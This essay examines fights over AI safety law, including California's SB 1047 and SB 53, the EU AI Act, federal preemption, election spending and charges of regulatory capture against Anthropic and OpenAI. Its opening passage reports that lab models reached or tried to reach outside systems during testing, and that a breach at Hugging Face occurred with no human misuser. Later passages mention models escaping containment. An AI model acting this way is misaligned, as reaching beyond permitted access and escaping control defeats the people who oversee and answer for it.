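SB 1047's supporters predicted that within a year, rejecting the bill would look even more clearly like a mistake. On cyberattacks, that took closer to two years, until Claude Mythos Preview and the breach at Hugging Face. The supporters' worry about such attacks now looks better founded than LeCun's dismissal of it. But the critics had a point about early rules. The bill's central ban applied to releasing a model, whereas by 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached or tried to reach outside systems while the companies were still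 testing them.

The argument from timing is therefore strongest against detailed technical standards and much weaker against a disclosure law like SB 53, which lets each lab choose and change its tests. The argument also weakens as evidence accumulates, and Amodei had dropped it by June 2026.

### The wrong target

Ng compared AI models with electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng concluded that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology.

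Companies and investors made the same case. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm invested in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener that the United States normally starts regulating technology when a product reaches consumers. It added that building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI and Meta's argument that it would discourage developers from releasing open models.

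Existing criminal law is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. It punishes people after the fact, which may not deter someone planning a mass killing. It also assumes that a person misused the model. Nobody had in the Hugging Face breach, so a law that covered only misuse would have had no user to punish. Ng's comparison to a motor doesn't account for this kind of case.

Open weights are a harder problem because a lab cannot see or switch off the copies of its model that other people run. A stranger could remove a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks, for example, and use it to attack a power grid. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School considered it essentially impossible for the developer of an open model to track changes to it or guarantee a working off switch. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open models, supported the bill's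 goal but wanted it changed to avoid harming open-source developers.

By August 2024, Wiener had amended the bill so that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models it still controlled. This addressed Li's warning that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source work. People who modified someone else's model took on a developer's duties only if they spent at least $10 million doing so, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described as a response to open-source concerns. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over what others might foreseeably do with its model.

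A lab could have met that duty by removing the safeguards itself, testing what the model could then do, and keeping the weights private if the results were bad. The stronger objection is that labs might have stopped releasing their most capable models openly. This would hurt academics and start-ups more than Google or OpenAI, and whether that harm is justified depends on how dangerous those models are. Neither objection applies much to disclosure rules, because a lab that publishes a model's weights can also publish a safety plan. Meta's positions fit that distinction, since it objected to SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step.

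### The same argument in Europe

In late 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU AI Act, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding duties on general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wanted the Act to regulate applications rather than the models themselves. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them.

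The start-ups lost on the main point, because the final Act put duties on general-purpose models. It did exempt open models from some of the paperwork unless they posed systemic risk.

Larger companies then objected to the Code of Practice. When Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. That same month, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Mensch, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties took effect on schedule.

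The lobbying has had more success since. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. By September 2026 Brussels had agreed to cut back the Act, and a team of 36 people was responsible for enforcement, according to The Next Web. But the duties on general-purpose models remained, and the proposed delay applied to the rules for applications, the kind Mensch had preferred. The size of the enforcement team may matter more to labs than anything their lobbyists changed in the text.

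### Losing ground to rivals

A law slows only the labs it covers. Kwon, Andreessen Horowitz and the trade associations all warned that SB 1047 would help China. In CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), trade groups told Newsom that the countries that benefited might not "play by the same rules". Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year.

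The best open-weight models are now Chinese, but SB 1047 can't have caused that, because Newsom vetoed it. The bill might have made the American position worse if it had become law, but there is no way to know.

Bengio and colleagues replied that the bill was less restrictive than China's AI rules. It also helps that the bill, as Wiener pointed out, covered anyone doing business in California, so a Chinese company selling there would have had to comply. But neither reply addresses a Chinese lab that serves its home market, or model weights that anyone can download. As in the two-lab example, a lab bound by a law that doesn't cover its rival can be worse off than it would be with no law.

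This is the only one of the four arguments that could count against every binding rule, including a well-written federal one. Its strength depends on how long a rule delays a lab. Publishing a safety plan takes little time, while an agency that can block a model could delay it for months. Some requirements would even protect the American lead. SB 1047 would have made labs secure their models against theft, and if a foreign government steals a lab's weights, the lab loses most of its advantage.

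A national law would also bind less careful rivals at home, so competition with them is a reason to support one. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have also asked the labs to agree on a pace of development and let outsiders verify it (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

### Why investors want preemption

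Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that big technology firms have "armies of lawyers", whereas start-ups must pay outside counsel. Fifty sets of state rules would multiply the expense. The firm also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional under a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs their local benefits. Opponents would have to win that argument in court against one state after another, whereas Congress could settle the matter at once by preempting the state laws.

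Supporters of SB 1047 said that start-ups had nothing to fear from a law limited to models costing over $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz replied that some of its start-ups had already raised more than that to train models. The criticism was fair, but SB 53 largely addresses it because few start-ups reach its revenue threshold.

Preemption also doesn't have to mean weaker rules. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not laws on using them. It would also have allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, heavier than California's, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from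 responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a more useful test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

### The money and the 2026 elections

Both sides spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Money |
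|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman | Light national rules that override state laws | About $100 million at launch, just over $20 million left after the election |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | State candidates friendly to the AI industry | $65 million committed by February 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic ($20 million in February 2026) and others | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on one House primary |

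The New York Times reported the figure for Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That total excludes Meta's money, which went to state races.

The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

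Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, and found that most of the money spent in competitive races had backed losing candidates. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That overstates them, since most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, and so did Bores. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but someone can oppose a nearby data centre without having any view on audits of frontier labs. The results do suggest that the money bought little, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

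### What OpenAI gave up

By September 2026 OpenAI had abandoned much of Kwon's case. It was backing California bills on frontier safety, a subject he had wanted to leave to Washington. According to The Next Web, OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a common baseline that Congress later adopts. OpenAI was also asking Congress to impose binding duties, so it no longer treated the race with China as a reason to avoid them. Lehane cited the jump in capabilities, but state laws probably also influenced the change, because OpenAI by then faced three of them and could no longer hope to avoid state regulation by opposing it.

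OpenAI kept part of the old argument and still wants federal experts to handle highly technical reviews and national security questions. It had not commented on a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions and a power to suspend AI companies from operating in the state.

Leading the Future still campaigns against state AI rules and pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. In 2026, TechNet cited the lack of national standards in opposing the Illinois audits, much as Meta had cited the lack of benchmarks in opposing SB 1047 two years earlier.

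## Whether the labs' support is self-serving or insincere

Critics make two charges against labs that ask for regulation. The first is regulatory capture, meaning that labs want strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. The second is hypocrisy, meaning that labs praise regulation in general and then weaken the bills that would impose it. The charges conflict on whether labs want strict rules, so evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

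### Rules as a barrier to competitors

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). A company gains a lot from a favourable rule and will work to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. A licensing requirement, for example, can keep new firms out of a market and let existing ones charge more.

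On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had just published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech about AI systems that nobody can fully explain or predict.

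According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. That didn't answer the charge, but Amodei (2025) did in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption and counted start-ups among its most important customers.

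Advocates of open-source AI worry more about who controls the technology than about paperwork. If rules make it too risky to publish a model's weights, everyone else has to rent models from a few large labs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei addressed this worry in August 2026 in an X post replying to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed frontier labs and helped smaller competitors, and that he wanted rules that left room for open weights but dealt with their particular risks. He also noted that open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because running them still takes a lot of computing power. Sacks was not persuaded. He wrote in the argument that followed that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute",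 while Sacks's own side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

Some of the accusers have interests of their own. Sacks, for example, is a venture capitalist. The LessWrong forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* uses that term for warning about capture in order to defeat regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation against Anthropic "a convenient line for the accelerationists". But an accuser with a motive can still be right, so it is better to look at what the rules would cost.

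### Who pays for compliance

Suppose complying with a law costs every company $10 million a year, whatever its size. The figure is invented, and publishing a safety plan probably costs much less.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

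Without a threshold, the smallest company's burden relative to revenue is 500 times the largest company's. This is the strongest form of the capture argument. The revenue assumed for the largest company is realistic, since Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026.

SB 53's threshold removes most of the problem for start-ups, although a small company that trains a frontier model still has some lighter duties, such as reporting incidents. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue is the most exposed. It pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion lab, and such a company might soon compete with that lab. A threshold can't fix this entirely, but legislators could phase in the duties as a company grows.

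Anthropic supported a high threshold, which is fairly strong evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, because a low threshold or none would have done more to shut out start-ups. The example also covers only fixed costs. A rule that delays the release of the most capable models burdens the labs that make them more than it burdens other developers.

### What researchers have found

Researchers have found more reason to worry about labs weakening rules than about labs using strict rules against competitors. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews that January and February with experts including congressional staff, academics and think-tank analysts. They asked what outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how companies were pursuing them. Their broad definition of capture includes successful lobbying for harmfully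 weak rules.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run already costs a billion dollars. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, was the most commonly cited channel of influence. It came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

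This was a small study of what outsiders believed. Wei and colleagues chose not to interview anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they finished before the fight over SB 1047 had really begun.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) later examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI dockets for signs that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Instead, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. The researchers concluded that there was little sign of capture through public comments alone, but companies also lobby in private, where their citations can't be counted.

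Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for a wider range of tactics and identified 249 instances. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation. That argument fits a campaign for weaker rules much better than one for strict rules. The study did not try to measure how often capture happens, and news articles are a poor guide to that because journalists tend to report conflict.

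### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

Anthropic (2024) told a California Assembly committee on 23 July that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators changed it substantially. It wanted labs to publish safety protocols but decide their contents themselves. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a lab failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. In exchange, labs would face more liability after harm occurred. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the lab's protocol in deciding whether the lab had taken reasonable care.

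By 21 August, when Anthropic wrote to Newsom, legislators had gone about halfway.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Narrowed it, but still let the Attorney General seek injunctions |
| Link liability to the quality of a lab's protocol | Adopted |
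| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow more time to report incidents (15 days instead of 72 hours) | Not adopted |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not adopted |

These changes weakened the bill. The original would have let the state sue over an inadequate protocol before anyone was hurt, whereas Anthropic mostly wanted to rely on the threat of lawsuits after a disaster. That threat is weaker if the damage would be more than a lab could pay. The amendments also helped the bill's chances less than Anthropic had hoped. The state Senate had already passed a stronger version 32 to 1 in May, and Newsom vetoed the weaker one.

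But Anthropic's later conduct is hard to explain as simple hypocrisy. In July it had promised to support the bill only if legislators accepted all its amendments. They didn't, so it had an easy excuse to oppose the bill. Instead, it wrote to Newsom in August that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. In the same letter, it predicted that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Amodei called for blocking power in June 2026, slightly sooner than that.

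Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill lacked the added liability that Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. The bill did include the published protocols and the 15-day deadline that Anthropic had wanted that year.

### OpenAI in Brussels and on SB 1047

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU AI Act. OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3, an early language model, was not a high-risk system in itself. The version the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

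The headline made OpenAI look worse than the facts justify. OpenAI wrote its paper in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and said officials had asked for its views. A company can also consistently want licences for much more capable models and light rules for GPT-3. Altman's remarks are harder to defend. Days after his Senate testimony, he suggested in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back.

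OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 is stronger evidence of insincerity. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote in August 2024 that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position and that it wanted federal rules. But the federal bills it was backing contained no binding safety duties, so the former employees' description was fair at the time.

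### OpenAI on SB 53 and liability in Illinois

In September 2026 OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported. But Lehane (2025) did not mention the bill in a letter to Newsom sent while legislators were still working on it. Lehane asked California to accept joining the EU Code and making a safety agreement with a federal agency as compliance, and OpenAI had already done or promised to do both. The EU Code is tied to a binding law, but the federal agreements were voluntary, as they were in the plan OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March 2025.

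Lehane also warned that regulation could drive start-ups out of the state. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally", as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. His language was harsh, but the final law did exempt start-ups from its main duties. OpenAI accepted SB 53 after it passed, but it would be misleading for the company to say it supported the law, because it offered no support when that could have helped.

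The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had used legal threats against supporters of SB 53. As part of its court battle with Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. OpenAI said it was looking into who funded the group. Whatever the reason, a small nonprofit may well feel threatened by a subpoena from a company it is lobbying against.

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited when people could sue AI developers over disasters, defined as events such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would have protected developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI said the bill focused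 on reducing serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Because SB 3444 used the word "recklessly", a lab that was merely careless would have kept its protection. In 2024 Anthropic had proposed that a poor safety protocol should count against a lab in court, whereas SB 3444 would have rewarded a lab for publishing a protocol. In the two-lab example, the bill would have lowered the penalty for skipping tests. OpenAI's support for it is the clearest case of a lab using the language of safety to back a bill that reduced its own responsibility. But OpenAI also backed the Illinois law that requires annual audits, so it was not opposing every burden.

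### Anthropic's leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess labs for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Stanciuc reported that labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Karpf had raised a similar worry in September, comparing evaluators who depend on the labs to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

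The draft did include a power to block models, but a narrow one. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the lab, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

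Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act were mostly alike on preemption, according to Hashim. Both would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

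That last point is the most damaging because it contradicts Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of SB 53, in which Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The court requirement is less of a contradiction because Anthropic had listed it as an option in its June proposal. Hashim also found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

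Anthropic had a reason to fear blocking power, because the government had restricted two of its models that June without a statute designed for the purpose. An administration could use such a power to punish or threaten a company it disliked. Hashim thought Anthropic was using the draft to try to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Judicial review is a reasonable safeguard against this, but self-certified evaluators do nothing to restrain a hostile official.

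Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. He said the threshold came from California law and that the preemption language would change to give states a clearer role. He defended the need for court review of the government's case, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the bill would not replace export controls. If that is right, the bill would not have prevented the June restrictions, which the government imposed through an export control directive.

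Cimino had compared the court process to emergency action on workplace safety. But in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that workplace law lets the government obtain a temporary order without first notifying the company. He wanted the government to be able to take down an AI model in the same way and argue in court afterward. He took the danger of political abuse seriously but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. His proposal seems better suited to a model that is escaping control, where a few days could matter, than to one whose risks are still in dispute.

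### Massachusetts and the statement against Anthropic

In 2026, a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The requirement goes well beyond the annual compliance audits in Illinois.

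Anthropic's break with its rivals over such a demanding bill is evidence against hypocrisy, but its position could still be a subtler form of regulatory capture. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money catching up. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Karpf argued that it supports only regulation that gives it an advantage. But he believed Amodei's concern about AI was genuine. If the practices are good, the public benefits when every lab has to adopt them, even if Anthropic benefits too.

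On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

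"Self-serving regulation" could describe either charge, and that ambiguity may have helped the statement attract such different people. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the center itself alleged Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills. But the signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't want stricter rules. The center's political arm had sponsored SB 1047, so the center knew about Anthropic's lobbying firsthand but also had a grievance. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The SB 1047 letters and the leaked draft are better evidence than the number of signatures.

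### What sincere support would look like

A lab could answer the charge of capture by supporting a rule that restricts it more than its rivals. A limit on how fast AI systems may build their successors would do this if the lab were ahead in automated research. Musk came close when he supported SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI, but the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing. A lab could also support larger fines. With $50 billion in revenue, it risks at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but a fine of 3 percent of revenue, the EU's maximum rate, would cost it $1.5 billion. A percentage also avoids fixed costs that fall mainly on small companies.

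Outsiders can check for hypocrisy more easily if labs publish the amendments they ask for. Anthropic's 2024 letters let people judge its lobbying clause by clause, but the public saw its 2026 draft only because it leaked. A sincere lab would also keep supporting a bill after legislators strengthened it, and would object publicly when its trade association fought a rule the lab claimed to want. Microsoft proposed licensing in 2023, but two years later its trade group BSA opposed SB 53, a much weaker measure, and Microsoft did not publicly disagree.

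None of these tests requires a lab to act against its own interests, since even a selfish lab can gain from a law that also binds its rivals. A lab's motives matter mainly because they help predict what it will do when a law starts to hurt it more than it helps.
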